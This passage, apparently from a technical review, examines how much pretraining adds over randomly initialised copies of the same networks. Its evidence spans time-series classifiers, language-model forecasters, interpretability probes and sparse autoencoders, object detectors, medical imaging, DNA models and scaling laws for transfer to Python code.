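| Mantis | 72.8% | 70.2% | 2.56 (−0.29 to 5.45) | 2.60 | 18 of 26 | 0.210 |
| MantisV2 | 72.1% | 69.5% | 2.58 (0.16 to 5.08) | 0.80 | 16 of 26 | 0.233 |
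| UniTS | 65.1% | 62.8% | 2.24 (0.80 to 3.83) | 0.40 | 18 of 27 | 0.107 |
| NuTime | 62.6% | 57.4% | 5.19 (2.80 to 7.85) | 4.20 | 21 of 26 | 0.002 |

Pretraining raised the average for every model, by 2.58 points overall. It helped in 127 of the 183 comparisons, made no difference in 3 and hurt in 53. Some of the gains and losses were much larger than the average. On a dataset of hand movements, the random copies of MOMENT-Small averaged 48.8% and the pretrained model 27.0%. On recordings of worms, the same model gained 21.5 points from pretraining.

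The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this consistent if pretraining did nothing. Seven tests give seven chances of a false alarm, so Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by seven, the next by six and so on. After correction, only NuTime's gain had a p-value below the usual limit of 0.05. A single test of all 183 comparisons gave a p-value below 0.001, but it counts the same datasets up to seven times, so they treat it as secondary.

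They warn that a non-significant result is not evidence that pretrained and random weights are equivalent. The interval for MOMENT-Large, for example, includes both zero and a gain of 4.8 points, which is nearly as large as NuTime's gain. With only 26 datasets that vary this much, the tests could easily miss a real benefit of two points. The evidence for a small average gain is good, but the evidence that any particular model other than NuTime gained is much weaker.

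The choice of architecture mattered more than pretraining. On the 24 datasets with results for every model, randomly initialised copies of Mantis averaged 69.8%, against 65.3% for pretrained NuTime and 65.0% for pretrained UniTS.

Three methods without pretraining did better still on those 24 datasets. ROCKET averaged 75.4%, and Hydra and Quant 75.2% each, compared with 73.1% for Mantis, the best pretrained model. ROCKET, which had the highest average, is built on random features. It slides thousands of short random patterns along the series and trains a linear classifier on the results. The comparison is a little unfair to the pretrained models, because each of their scores is an average over four classifiers, while ROCKET, Hydra and Quant each used their own classifier. Mantis also had a better average rank than Quant.

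Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim limit their conclusions to frozen models used for classification. Fine-tuning might use pretrained knowledge that a classifier trained on the frozen model's outputs can't access.

### Forecasting with the language model removed

A more drastic control removes the pretrained network altogether. Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) did this in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* with three forecasters built around language models: Time-LLM, which uses LLaMA, and CALF and OneFitsAll, which use GPT-2. For each forecaster, they made one version without the language model and two that replaced it with either a single attention layer or a single transformer block, trained from random weights.

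Across 13 datasets with two error measures each, one of the simpler versions scored best in all 26 cases for Time-LLM, 22 for CALF and 19 for OneFitsAll. These counts overstate the case against language models, because each original competed against three alternatives. If all four versions were equally good, one of the three alternatives would score best by chance in about 75% of cases, or 19 or 20 out of 26, which matches OneFitsAll's result.

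It is fairer to compare each original only with the version that has no language model. On the published averages, that version did better in 16 of 26 cases for Time-LLM, 18 for CALF and 13 for OneFitsAll. This still supports the main conclusion of Tan and colleagues, that the language models contributed little or nothing on these datasets. They also made training much slower. Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes to train on weather data, while the simpler versions took about two.

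They also ran CALF in all four conditions on eight datasets. With the language model frozen, pretrained weights gave lower errors than random ones on 14 of 16 scores, though never by more than about 3%. With the language model trained, pretrained weights gave lower errors on only 7. This resembles the GPT-2 image experiments, where training the body removed much of the benefit of pretraining. However, the trained comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because they trained only small adapters in the pretrained model but all the weights in the random one.

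Two later studies argue that Tan and colleagues' datasets were too small to reveal what a language model can add. *From Tokenizer Bias to Backbone Capability* replaced GPT-2's weights with simple diagonal matrices, which passed the input through almost unchanged. On small datasets this did as well as real GPT-2, which suggests that the trained input and output layers could handle those datasets alone. The researchers then trained those layers on about 100 million samples and tested the models on unseen datasets. On electricity use, the squared error was 0.263 with GPT-2's weights and 0.921 with the diagonal ones. GPT-2's frozen weights clearly helped, but the comparison didn't include a frozen GPT-2 with random weights, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from training on text.

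*Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting* did include random weights, and trained on 55 datasets at once. Its largest effect was on NASDAQ stock data, which the models had not seen in training:

| Language model | Error, pretrained weights | Error, random weights | Error, no language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.735 | 1.955 | 1.854 |
| Trained | 0.749 | 0.793 | 1.023 |

Pretraining cut the error by more than half with the language model frozen, but by only about 6% with it trained. The frozen random network was again worse than no network at all, apparently because it stood between the input and output layers and made their job harder. (The counts of 17 out of 17 from this study, given earlier, each hold on one of its two error measures. The other measure has one exception in one case and two in the other.)

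The models also received a written description of each dataset along with the numbers. A pretrained language model can use that text and a frozen random one mostly can't, so part of the gain may come from reading the description rather than from skill with numbers. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) calls the evidence on language models in forecasting mixed. It warns that removing the language model while also changing the preprocessing or the tuning budget doesn't isolate the value of language pretraining, because it tests a different system.

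### Interpretability tools on untrained networks

Half of Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim's classifiers were effectively linear probes, so their results show how well a probe can do on an untrained network. The information the probe finds may already have been in the input and passed through the random layers. Running the same probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network being probed measures how much of the score comes from this. The random-label control tasks from the first section measure how much the probe can memorise, so they don't replace a random network.

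The measured benefit of pretraining also depends on the probe. With one linear classifier, pretrained Mantis beat its randomly initialised copies by only 0.38 points, but with one of the nonlinear classifiers it beat them by 4.71. Someone who ran only the linear probe would have concluded that pretraining contributed almost nothing.

Attention patterns can be misleading in a similar way. In one of Zhong and Andreas's random transformers, one attention head linked each value to its marker, and a head in the next layer used this link to find the answer. Researchers see the same arrangement in fully trained networks, but here the attention weights stayed random and only the embeddings were trained. Zhong and Andreas take this as a warning against trying to understand a network from its weight matrices without also looking at how it behaves on real data.

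Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one very wide hidden layer. It is trained to reproduce a language model's internal activity with only a few hidden units active at a time. Researchers hope that each hidden unit, or latent, will respond to one recognisable concept. To check this at scale, they have a language model describe what activates a latent, then test whether the description predicts the latent's activity on other text.

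Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models, including one with statistics-only initialisation. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the descriptions of latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Scores fell close to chance when each token got a new random embedding every time it appeared, so the test does not pass everything.

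A random network still responds similarly to the same word each time, so a latent that responds to one word is easy to find and describe. Heap and colleagues checked for this by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as it should if the latents there represent more abstract ideas, but stayed low in random models. Heap and colleagues conclude that a good average score for the descriptions doesn't prove that sparse autoencoders find something real in trained models, but they don't rule it out.

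Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, reversed the experiment by using a trained language model and randomising parts of the autoencoder. In their main comparison, the partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and normal ones scored 0.90. On a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French, the partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.73 and normal ones 0.72.

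The restricted autoencoders in these close results were only partly random. Each latent's direction started at random but could turn by up to 37 degrees during training. That leaves a lot of room to learn, because two random directions in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. With the directions completely frozen, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 for normal autoencoders at the same settings. The completely frozen version still tied with the normal one at 0.70 on a test of whether a single latent could identify a topic or a language, but with over 70,000 latents, one will often match the concept by luck.

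## Training from random initialisation at several model sizes

The random networks in the last section stayed mostly frozen. Researchers also train all the weights to test whether a randomly initialised network can match its pretrained copy. They repeat the test at several sizes because a gain measured on one network may be due more to that network's size than to pretraining.

### Giving the random start a fair chance

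The pretrained and randomly initialised copies rarely need the same training. The random copy still has to learn simple features, such as edges in a picture, that the pretrained copy already has. If both train only for the number of steps that suits fine-tuning, the comparison measures how fast they learn rather than the scores they could reach. Each copy also needs its own learning-rate search, as the rerun of the GPT-2 experiments showed.

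Normalisation layers can also put the randomly initialised copy at a disadvantage, though this is less obvious. Batch norm standardises the numbers inside a network using averages over the batch, the group of examples processed together. These averages are unreliable when the batch is small. Researchers can avoid the problem in a pretrained network by reusing the averages from pretraining, but a randomly initialised network has none.

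Regularisation stops a network from memorising its training examples, such as by randomly rescaling the pictures. The right amount depends on how much data there is and may differ between the two copies.

Wu and colleagues made their small networks by removing layers from BERT, which probably understates how much pretraining can help a shallow network. The alternative is to pretrain each small network from scratch, which takes more compute.

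### Object detectors that catch up

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. In 2018, researchers usually built detectors on a network pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) tested whether this pretraining was necessary. They used COCO, which has about 118,000 training photographs with roughly seven labelled objects in each. They measured average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when the names are correct and the boxes fit closely.

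"Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training" made only two changes to Mask R-CNN, a standard detector. It used normalisation layers that work with small batches in both the randomly initialised and pretrained models, because each processor handled only two images at a time, too few for ordinary batch norm. It also trained for up to 540,000 steps, three times the usual 180,000. The other settings, including the learning rate, were ones that earlier researchers had chosen for fine-tuning.

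| Network and start | 180,000 steps | 270,000 | 360,000 | 450,000 | 540,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random | 36.8 | 39.5 | 40.6 | 40.7 | 41.3 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained | 40.3 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 41.1 |
| ResNet-101, random | 38.2 | 41.0 | 41.8 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
| ResNet-101, pretrained | 41.8 | 42.3 | 42.3 | 41.9 | 42.2 |

Stopping at 180,000 steps would have shown a pretraining gain of about 3.5 points for both networks, but the gain had disappeared by 540,000 steps. The randomly initialised copies' final leads of 0.2 and 0.5 points are too small to mean much, but the tie is convincing because the settings favoured the pretrained copies.

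The result held for other networks too. ResNeXt-152, which needs about four times as much computation as ResNet-101, scored 50.9 from random weights and 50.3 from pretrained ones. VGG-16, an older design without normalisation layers, scored 35.2 from random weights and 35.6 from pretrained ones.

The random copy trains for up to three times as many steps, but the pretrained copy had already trained on ImageNet. He and colleagues count that as 100 passes through 1.28 million pictures, or 128 million views. Fine-tuning for 180,000 steps adds about 2.8 million views of COCO pictures, while the longest run from random weights uses about 8.5 million. COCO pictures are much larger, so the two routes process almost the same number of pixels, about 9.4 trillion for pretraining plus fine-tuning and 9.1 trillion for training from scratch. Pretraining therefore saves computation mainly for people who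 can download the weights.

Part of the tie may come from a mismatch between the two tasks, since a network learns little about exactly where things are from classifying photographs. When He and colleagues counted only boxes that fitted closely, the randomly initialised networks scored 1.0 and 0.8 points higher than the pretrained ones. On a task that requires locating points on the human body, the randomly initialised network had already matched the pretrained one by 180,000 steps, at 65.6 against 65.5. Pretraining on a task closer to detection might have given a more lasting gain.

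The random copies stopped catching up when there were very few pictures:

| COCO training pictures | Pretrained, AP | Random, AP |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

With 35,000 images and the original settings, even the pretrained network overfitted. He and colleagues therefore searched for settings that suited the pretrained network and used them for the randomly initialised network too, which still matched the pretrained network's score. With 1,000 images, the randomly initialised network eventually fitted its training images as well as the pretrained one did, but it performed poorly on new images. Searching separately for the best settings for the randomly initialised network raised its score only to 5.4.

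The benefit of pretraining depends on more than the number of training pictures. On PASCAL VOC, another detection dataset, the random network reached 77.6 and the pretrained one 82.7, although VOC has about 15,000 training pictures and the random network trained for eight times as many steps. VOC pictures average only 2.3 labelled objects and cover 20 categories, compared with COCO's 80, which He and colleagues suspect has much the same effect as having fewer pictures. A later section covers how the gain changes with the amount of task data.

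When a randomly initialised copy catches up with the fine-tuned one, as it did on full COCO, pretraining was not necessary to reach that score on that task. The fine-tuned copy may still use its pretrained features, since two networks can reach the same score in different ways. *Understanding the Effects of Pre Training for Object Detectors via Eigenspectrum* (2019) reports that detectors trained from scratch behave differently from fine-tuned ones, even when their accuracy is similar.

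### Medical images and smaller networks

COCO and ImageNet both consist of everyday photographs. Medical images look quite different, and the signs of disease are often tiny, but researchers commonly started from ImageNet weights for them too. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) tested this practice on about 250,000 photographs of the retina. The task was to detect diabetic eye disease serious enough to need a specialist. The score is AUC, the chance that the network ranks a random eye with disease this serious above a random eye without it, so guessing gives 50%.

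ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 are standard ImageNet networks with enough capacity to separate 1,000 classes. Raghu and colleagues compared them with four small, much simpler networks called CBR, each with four or five plain layers. They pretrained each CBR network separately on ImageNet.

| Network | Weights | AUC, random start | AUC, pretrained start | ImageNet accuracy (top five guesses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
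| ResNet-50 | 23.6 million | 96.4% | 96.7% | 92% |
| Inception-v3 | 22.9 million | 96.6% | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 million | 96.2% | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| CBR-LargeW | 8.4 million | 95.8% | 95.8% | 75.1% |
| CBR-Small | 2.1 million | 95.7% | 95.8% | 67.6% |
| CBR-Tiny | 1.1 million | 95.8% | 95.8% | 73.5% |

ResNet-50's gain of 0.3 points is larger than the variation between its three runs, so it is probably real but tiny. The smaller networks gained at most 0.1 points. CBR-Tiny has about a twentieth of ResNet-50's weights and came within a point of it without pretraining.

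Raghu and colleagues then trained three of the networks on only 5,000 retina pictures. Pretraining raised ResNet-50 from 92.2% to 94.6%, CBR-LargeT from 93.6% to 93.9%, and CBR-LargeW from 93.6% to 93.7%.

When data was scarce, pretraining raised ResNet-50's score by 2.4 points, but switching to a smaller network without pretraining would have gained 1.4 of those points. A researcher who tested only ResNet-50 would have missed this. Pretrained ResNet-50 still had the best score, 0.7 points above the best pretrained small network, so pretraining a large network did have some value here.

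Raghu and colleagues conclude that pretraining mainly helps the large networks. Their own chest x-ray scores don't fit that rule. They trained five of the networks to detect five conditions, using about 223,000 x-rays. Averaged over the five conditions, pretraining changed the scores by these amounts:

| Network | Mean change in AUC from pretraining, in points |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −0.2 |
| CBR-LargeT | +0.1 |
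| CBR-LargeW | +1.8 |
| CBR-Small | +0.7 |
| CBR-Tiny | +1.2 |

The largest network gained least here. On oedema (fluid in the lungs), CBR-Tiny rose from 84.9% to 89.8%, while ResNet-50 rose only from 88.3% to 88.9%. Many of these scores vary by about a point between runs, so the exact order is uncertain, but the gains show no sign of growing with size.

Other evidence on size is just as mixed. Wu and colleagues found that the gain grew with depth for BERT on scrambled sentences, but the way they made the shallow networks could have produced that pattern. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim tested frozen time-series models and found that the gain did not rise steadily from small to large MOMENT models.

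The six networks in the retina study differ in more than size. ResNet-50 is far deeper than the CBR networks and has a different design. The CBR networks did much worse on ImageNet, so they may have had less useful knowledge to transfer. Raghu and colleagues also used standard settings instead of tuning each network. Any of these factors could affect the gain from pretraining.

### Why large networks keep their starting weights

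Raghu and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to see what training had changed inside the networks. CCA takes the outputs of two layers on the same pictures and finds a weighted sum of the units in each layer such that the two sums rise and fall together as closely as possible. It then repeats this for further pairs of sums. High correlations mean that the two layers carry similar information, even if they divide it among their units differently. The comparison can be between one layer before and after training or between layers in two separate networks.

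The lowest layers changed least in every network, and they changed much less in ResNet-50 than in the small networks, even when ResNet-50 started from random weights. The similarity between two ResNets' first layers before training strongly predicted their similarity afterwards, with a fit of 0.75 in one comparison and 0.84 in another, where 1 is perfect prediction. One of these comparisons was between two random starts, which had no pretrained features to preserve. CBR-Small showed no such relationship.

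The starting weights had less effect on the later layers. Raghu and colleagues fine-tuned two ResNet-50s from the same pretrained weights and found a similarity of 0.87 between their first layers, compared with 0.65 for two that started from different random weights. In the last block, the similarities were 0.31 and 0.28.

These results make model size a confounder, because it can produce an apparent benefit of pretraining. The survival of pretrained edge detectors in a fine-tuned ResNet-50 is weak evidence that the retina task needs them, since random filters survive training in that network too. A ResNet-50 that starts from random weights also has to do the task with first-layer filters that are still partly random, while a small network replaces more of its own. Some of the large network's gain from pretraining may therefore come from avoiding this handicap, which affects smaller networks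 less.

Fine-tuning CBR-Small erased some of the edge detectors it had learned on ImageNet, and training it from scratch produced none. Its retina scores were nearly identical either way, so those detectors were evidently unnecessary for that task.

The learning rate could also be part of the explanation here. Raghu and colleagues used one rate for every network on the retina task. If that rate produced smaller steps relative to ResNet-50's weights than to CBR-Small's, ResNet-50 would stay closer to its initial weights for that reason. Measuring how far the weights move at several learning rates would separate this effect from that of size.

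### When a small pretrained network wins

More recent image studies have found larger gains. In the microscope study from the first section, *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification*, the task was to identify a cell's type from a small picture of it. EfficientNet-B0, the smallest network in the comparison, reached 90.0% accuracy after pretraining, while the much larger EfficientNet-B5 reached only 88.0% from random weights.

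That comparison changes both the size and the starting weights, so comparisons between models of equal size are more informative. Pretraining added 3.4 points to EfficientNet-B5 and 2.7 to ViT-B/16, an image transformer. Moving from pretrained B0 to pretrained B5 added only 1.4, so pretraining helped more than the extra size did on this task. The study doesn't include a B0 trained from scratch, so it can't show whether small networks gain less from pretraining.

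A further experiment suggests that B0 was large enough for the task, given a better training signal. When the researchers trained it to match both the correct labels and the predictions of a pretrained B5, it reached 91.5%, slightly above B5's 91.4%.

*Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026) reports a brain-scan competition in which 16 of 19 pretrained entries ranked above a baseline that had no pretraining and learned from the same labelled scans. Only two ranked above a second baseline, whose labelled scans came from the same distribution as the test. On one task, the best entry beat the first baseline by 17.2 points but the second by only 1.75, so better-matched labelled scans raised the score by nearly as much as everything the winning team had done. These gaps do not cleanly measure the effect of pretraining, because the teams also chose their own networks and the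 report uses the best of many entries on each task.

### DNA models without their pretraining

Biologists have pretrained many language models on DNA, treating it as text with a four-letter alphabet. In *Genomic Foundationless Models*, posted in 2024 and later revised for a 2026 conference, Vishniakov and colleagues compared seven such models with randomly initialised copies on 52 tasks. *Improving Genomic Models via Task-Specific Self-Pretraining* (2025) cites the 2024 version as showing that randomly initialised models can match or beat pretrained ones, for example in finding enhancers (stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity).

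The conference version is more moderate. It describes the random copies as strong baselines and the gains from pretraining as modest and dependent on the tokenizer, which divides the DNA into tokens. Models that read one letter at a time often did as well as larger pretrained models that read longer fragments, though models that read longer fragments did seem to benefit from pretraining.

A plausible reason is that a network that reads single letters has only four tokens to learn, and each appears constantly in the training data. With a vocabulary of thousands of fragments, some may appear only a few times in a small task dataset, so the network depends more on having learned them during pretraining.

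Karpinsky, Mozziconacci and Delcey (2026), in *DNA Language Models*, ran a similar test with three networks on 28 datasets. DNABERT-2 is a transformer with 117 million weights and a vocabulary of 4,096 fragments. The other two read single letters and are convolutional networks, which look for short local patterns. The largest version of ConvNova, one of these two, has 27 million weights. The score is the correlation between predicted and true labels, multiplied by 100, so guessing gives about 0.

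| Network | Pretrained | Random start | Pretraining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNABERT-2 | 66.88 | 45.97 | 20.91 |
| ConvNova | 61.08 | 61.30 | −0.22 |
| U-Net | 57.82 | 57.45 | 0.37 |

Pretraining was essential for DNABERT-2 and did almost nothing for the other two models. Without it, DNABERT-2 scored 37 points lower at predicting where proteins called transcription factors attach to human DNA, but only 3 points lower at telling virus variants apart, the task with the largest dataset (over 70,000 sequences).

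Karpinsky and colleagues think that the transformer needs pretraining to learn long-range patterns, while the convolutional networks can learn short ones from the labelled data. But their tokenizer experiments suggest that much of DNABERT-2's low score from a random start may come from reading fragments instead of single letters. When they gave the convolutional networks fragments, ConvNova fell from 61.08 to 49.68 and U-Net from 57.82 to 34.45. They did not train a randomly initialised DNABERT-2 on single letters, which would have tested this explanation.

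The randomly initialised DNABERT-2 may also have trained too briefly. Karpinsky and colleagues followed the fine-tuning procedure published with DNABERT-2, which suits a pretrained network, and they don't mention a longer schedule or separate learning rate for the random one. On COCO, stopping at the usual fine-tuning length produced a false gain from pretraining of about 3.5 points. A gain of 21 points is less likely to disappear completely with longer training, but it could well shrink.

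*DART-Eval* (2024) found that simple networks trained from scratch matched or beat much larger fine-tuned DNA models. This is useful to someone choosing a tool, but it doesn't measure what pretraining added, because the networks have different architectures. *DNAZEN* (2025) found that starting from random weights worked about as well as starting from DNABERT-2 on most tasks involving chemical marks on the proteins that package DNA. But DNAZEN has its own pretraining stage, so the model that started from random weights appears to have been pretrained too.

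Pretrained and randomly initialised networks can also tie because neither has learned the task well. scGPT is a model pretrained on gene activity in single cells. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (2025) tested it on predicting how that activity changes after scientists alter a gene. The researchers trained ten networks per dataset, and the average difference between pretrained and random starts was 0.004, with a p-value of 0.89. But simple methods did better than the best deep networks. Pretraining gave scGPT no detectable help with this task, but another model might make better use of the same pretraining data.

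### When training from scratch fails

When a randomly initialised model never learns the task, the result is harder to interpret than when it matches the pretrained one. Chandok and Park (2026) report such a failure in *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation*. They built nine simulated annotation tasks, such as following cells through a series of images or marking the roads on a map, and trained a transformer to predict where a person would click next from screenshots of the annotation program. After pretraining on several tasks, the model adapted efficiently to a new one through fine-tuning, whereas training from scratch on the new task failed entirely.

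"From scratch" applies only loosely here, because all of the multi-task models process the screenshots with DINOv2, a pretrained image network that Chandok and Park keep frozen. The comparison apparently concerns only the transformer on top of DINOv2, so the experiment measures the value of training on other annotation tasks rather than of pretraining in general.

The failure also doesn't prove that the network couldn't have learned the job from scratch. In a separate experiment, Chandok and Park trained a network with 95 million weights on only one job, and it learned that job. Its accuracy at placing markers precisely stayed low until its overall error had fallen far enough, then rose sharply. If they had stopped training before that rise, the network would have looked incapable. The failure on the new job may likewise come from too few examples or training steps.

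Among models of 25 million to 320 million weights trained from random initialisation, a tenfold increase in size cut the data needed by about two-thirds. With a fixed amount of computation, though, the 25-million-weight model did better than the 320-million-weight one because it could train for longer. A failure at one size and compute budget is therefore weak evidence about other combinations.

The training error helps to identify why a randomly initialised network does poorly. If it stays high, the network has not learned even its training examples, and a better learning rate, different normalisation or a longer run might fix that. If it is low but the test score is poor, as in He and colleagues' run with 1,000 images, the network needs more data or a better bias towards solutions that generalise. Pretraining can help in either case, but only the second gives good reason to think it supplied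 something the task data lacked.

Another check is to pretrain the network on the task's own inputs, without their labels. *Improving Genomic Models via Task-Specific Self-Pretraining* reports that Amos and colleagues (2024) did this with transformers on long-sequence tasks and closed much of the gap to more specialised architectures. Since the pretraining used no outside data, the transformers' poor scores from random initialisation had come largely from how they were trained, rather than from anything missing in the data.

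## How the benefit changes with the amount of task data

In experiments by He and colleagues, ImageNet pretraining did not improve object detectors trained on 35,000 COCO images, but it raised their scores by more than 6 points when they were trained on 1,000. A researcher who tested only one of those sizes would have misjudged how much ImageNet weights help. Raghu and colleagues also found that pretraining helped a ResNet-50 more when it had fewer retinal images to train on.

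Pretraining can add about the same number of points at two dataset sizes yet replace different amounts of task data, so comparing only the gap in score can mislead. On COCO, pretraining added 6.4 points with 1,000 pictures and 6.7 with 3,500. With 1,000 pictures, the pretrained detector scored 9.9, slightly more than the randomly initialised one scored with 3,500, so pretraining had replaced over 2,500 pictures. With 3,500 pictures, the pretrained detector scored 16.0. Judging by its scores at 3,500 and 10,000 pictures, the randomly initialised detector would have needed about 5,300 to match that, so pretraining had replaced only about 1,800.

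This method takes more runs because the randomly initialised network must be scored at a range of dataset sizes. But it measures the benefit in labelled examples, which is useful to anyone who pays for labels.

### Transfer measured in characters of Python

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, built a general method on this idea. Their task was to predict the next token of Python code, and their score was the loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct token a higher probability. They worked in four steps:

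1. They trained transformers of many sizes from random weights on larger and larger samples of Python, stopping each run when the loss on held-out code was lowest. This gave a curve of loss against data for each model size.
2. They pretrained models of the same sizes on 24 billion characters of web pages, books and Wikipedia, then fine-tuned them on the same samples of Python.
3. For each fine-tuned model, they found how much Python a scratch model of the same size needed to reach the same loss, and subtracted the Python used in fine-tuning. They call the remainder the effective data transferred.
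4. They fitted a formula to the results.

The formula is

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

where D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data (both in characters), and N is the number of weights outside the embeddings. For pretraining on text, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38. Hernandez and colleagues also pretrained on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. That raised k to 210,000 and lowered α to 0.096, but left β at 0.38.

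For a model with 40 million weights, pretrained on text and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, D_F^α is about 9.7 and N^β is about 774, so D_T is 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or about 142 million characters. In the table, one part of this example changes at a time. The multiplier in the last column is the total effective data, D_F + D_T, divided by D_F.

| Pretraining data | Weights | Python for fine-tuning | Extra Python replaced | Multiplier |
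|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 40 million | 300,000 | 142 million | 475 |
| Text | 40 million | 3 million | 215 million | 73 |
| Text | 400 million | 300,000 | 342 million | 1,140 |
| Text and other code | 40 million | 300,000 | 546 million | 1,820 |

Hernandez and colleagues mark the first case on one of their graphs with a D_T of about 1,000 times D_F, twice what the formula gives. Rounding in the published coefficients could explain a difference of only about 20%, so the formula is best treated as accurate to within a factor of about two.

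Pretraining replaces more Python in the second row than in the first, but its multiplier is far smaller, so whether the value of pretraining rises or falls with task data depends on the measure. The gap in loss between the pretrained model and one trained from scratch normally falls too, because each extra character of Python improves the model trained from scratch less when it already has plenty.

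Model size affects the benefit of pretraining more than the amount of fine-tuning data does. A model ten times larger gets 2.4 times as much from its pretraining, about the same increase as from fine-tuning on a hundred times more Python. With a fixed small sample of Python, models trained from scratch stopped improving as they grew, while pretrained ones kept improving. The evidence that large models gain more from pretraining is clearer here than in the mixed results on retina pictures and chest x-rays, because the Python models differ only in size, but it comes from a single task.

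The pretraining text might have contained some Python, in which case part of the apparent transfer would be practice at the task. Without any fine-tuning, the larger text models did about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. Hernandez and colleagues therefore added that much Python to the text. If Python already in the text had explained the result, this would have doubled the effective data. The effective data instead increased by a factor of 4.5, so most of the benefit must have come from the text itself.

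The formula holds only when Python is scarce. Hernandez and colleagues estimated how much Python each size of model needs to get within about 1% of the loss it would reach with unlimited data. The formula fits poorly above a tenth of that amount, because the loss curves for models trained from scratch lie almost on top of each other there, and a small error in the loss produces a large error in the estimated amount of data. Runs on the smallest samples ended before the learning rate had finished its initial rise, which may have affected their scores.

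### When pretraining makes the result worse

Models with about a million weights reached a lower loss from random initialisation than from pretrained weights once they had more than 100 million characters of Python to learn from. Some small pretrained models still had a higher loss than models trained from random initialisation even with 10 or 100 times the Python a model of their size could make good use of. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification. They suggest that pretraining can leave the weights in a state from which the network has trouble adapting, which makes them a particularly bad initialisation. D_T is negative in these cases, but the formula can't produce a negative number.

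A poorly chosen learning rate is an obvious possible cause of ossification. Hernandez and colleagues used settings that earlier researchers had chosen for training from scratch on ordinary text. They did try other learning rates for fine-tuning, but on larger models with small datasets, whereas ossification appeared in smaller models with large datasets. They accept that better tuning might remove it, and that large models might not show it at all. A poor learning rate had also made a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 look worse than a frozen one, so researchers should do a proper search over learning rates before treating ossification as a property of pretrained weights.

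Poor pretraining data can have a similar effect. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) describes models pretrained on text in which a large share of the tokens were repeats, with the number of repeats chosen to do the most damage. After fine-tuning on Python, these models did worse than models trained from scratch. For a model with 800 million weights, the harm was equivalent to making the network 1.6 times smaller. For several billion tokens of fine-tuning, the damaged model did much worse than one pretrained on text without repeats, but it eventually caught up. Because the experiment was designed to do harm, it doesn't show that repetition caused the ossification reported in 2021.

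### Later tests of the data effect

Most researchers expect pretraining to help more when labels are scarce, and the survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) reports this as the general finding. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), for example, pretrained models on data generated by simple procedures, then fine-tuned them on samples of 1,000 to 108,446 molecules. The advantage over random initialisation grew steadily as the sample shrank.

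*To Pretrain or Not to Pretrain* (2020) is less relevant to this point than it looks. It found that with millions of labelled texts, a simple LSTM could compete with fine-tuned BERT-style models. But the two kinds of network have different architectures, so the comparison doesn't measure what pretraining added. The LSTM also improved significantly when given BERT's pretrained token embeddings, so pretraining was evidently still useful with that much data.

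The pattern was more complicated for satellite radar images. *Data-Efficient ConvNeXt Pretraining for High-Resolution Sentinel-1 GRD SAR Representation Learning* (2026) compared pretrained and random starting weights on four tasks, using from 1% to 50% of the labels and five seeds for each comparison. Pretraining helped significantly in all 20 comparisons. On a flood-mapping task, the gain was largest with 1% of the labels (30 examples) and shrank as more labels were used. On the other three tasks, the gain rose to a peak at 5% to 10% of the labels, then shrank.

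On two tasks, the pretrained radar models needed only 10% to 25% of the labels to match a randomly initialised model trained on all of them. On the other two, they needed 25% to 50%. These results may overstate the benefit of pretraining, because the researchers trained both kinds of network with smaller learning rates in the earlier layers. That protects features a pretrained network already has, but a randomly initialised network still has to learn them.

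The benefit of more pretraining data can rise with the amount of task data. *Pre-Training for Simulation-Based Science* (2026) found this pattern for jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. More pretraining data improved the results almost regardless of the pretraining method when labelled jets were plentiful, but most methods showed essentially no improvement when they were scarce. The researchers warn that this may depend on the very small model they used.

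Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, fitted the Python formula to heart recordings. On three diagnostic tasks close to the pretraining task, the exponents for fine-tuning data were 1.78, 1.85 and 2.59, compared with 0.18 for Python. An exponent above 1 means that the multiplier rises as task data grows. At 1.78, with ten times as many recordings, pretraining would be worth 60 times as many extra recordings, so the multiplier would rise sixfold. On a more distant task, detecting structural heart disease, the exponent was only 0.42.

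Such steep growth can't continue for long, so these exponents probably describe a narrow range of data. Li and colleagues also fitted them to points picked at random from smoothed curves. Where the curve for training from scratch is nearly flat, a small difference in loss corresponds to a lot of data, which could inflate the exponents.

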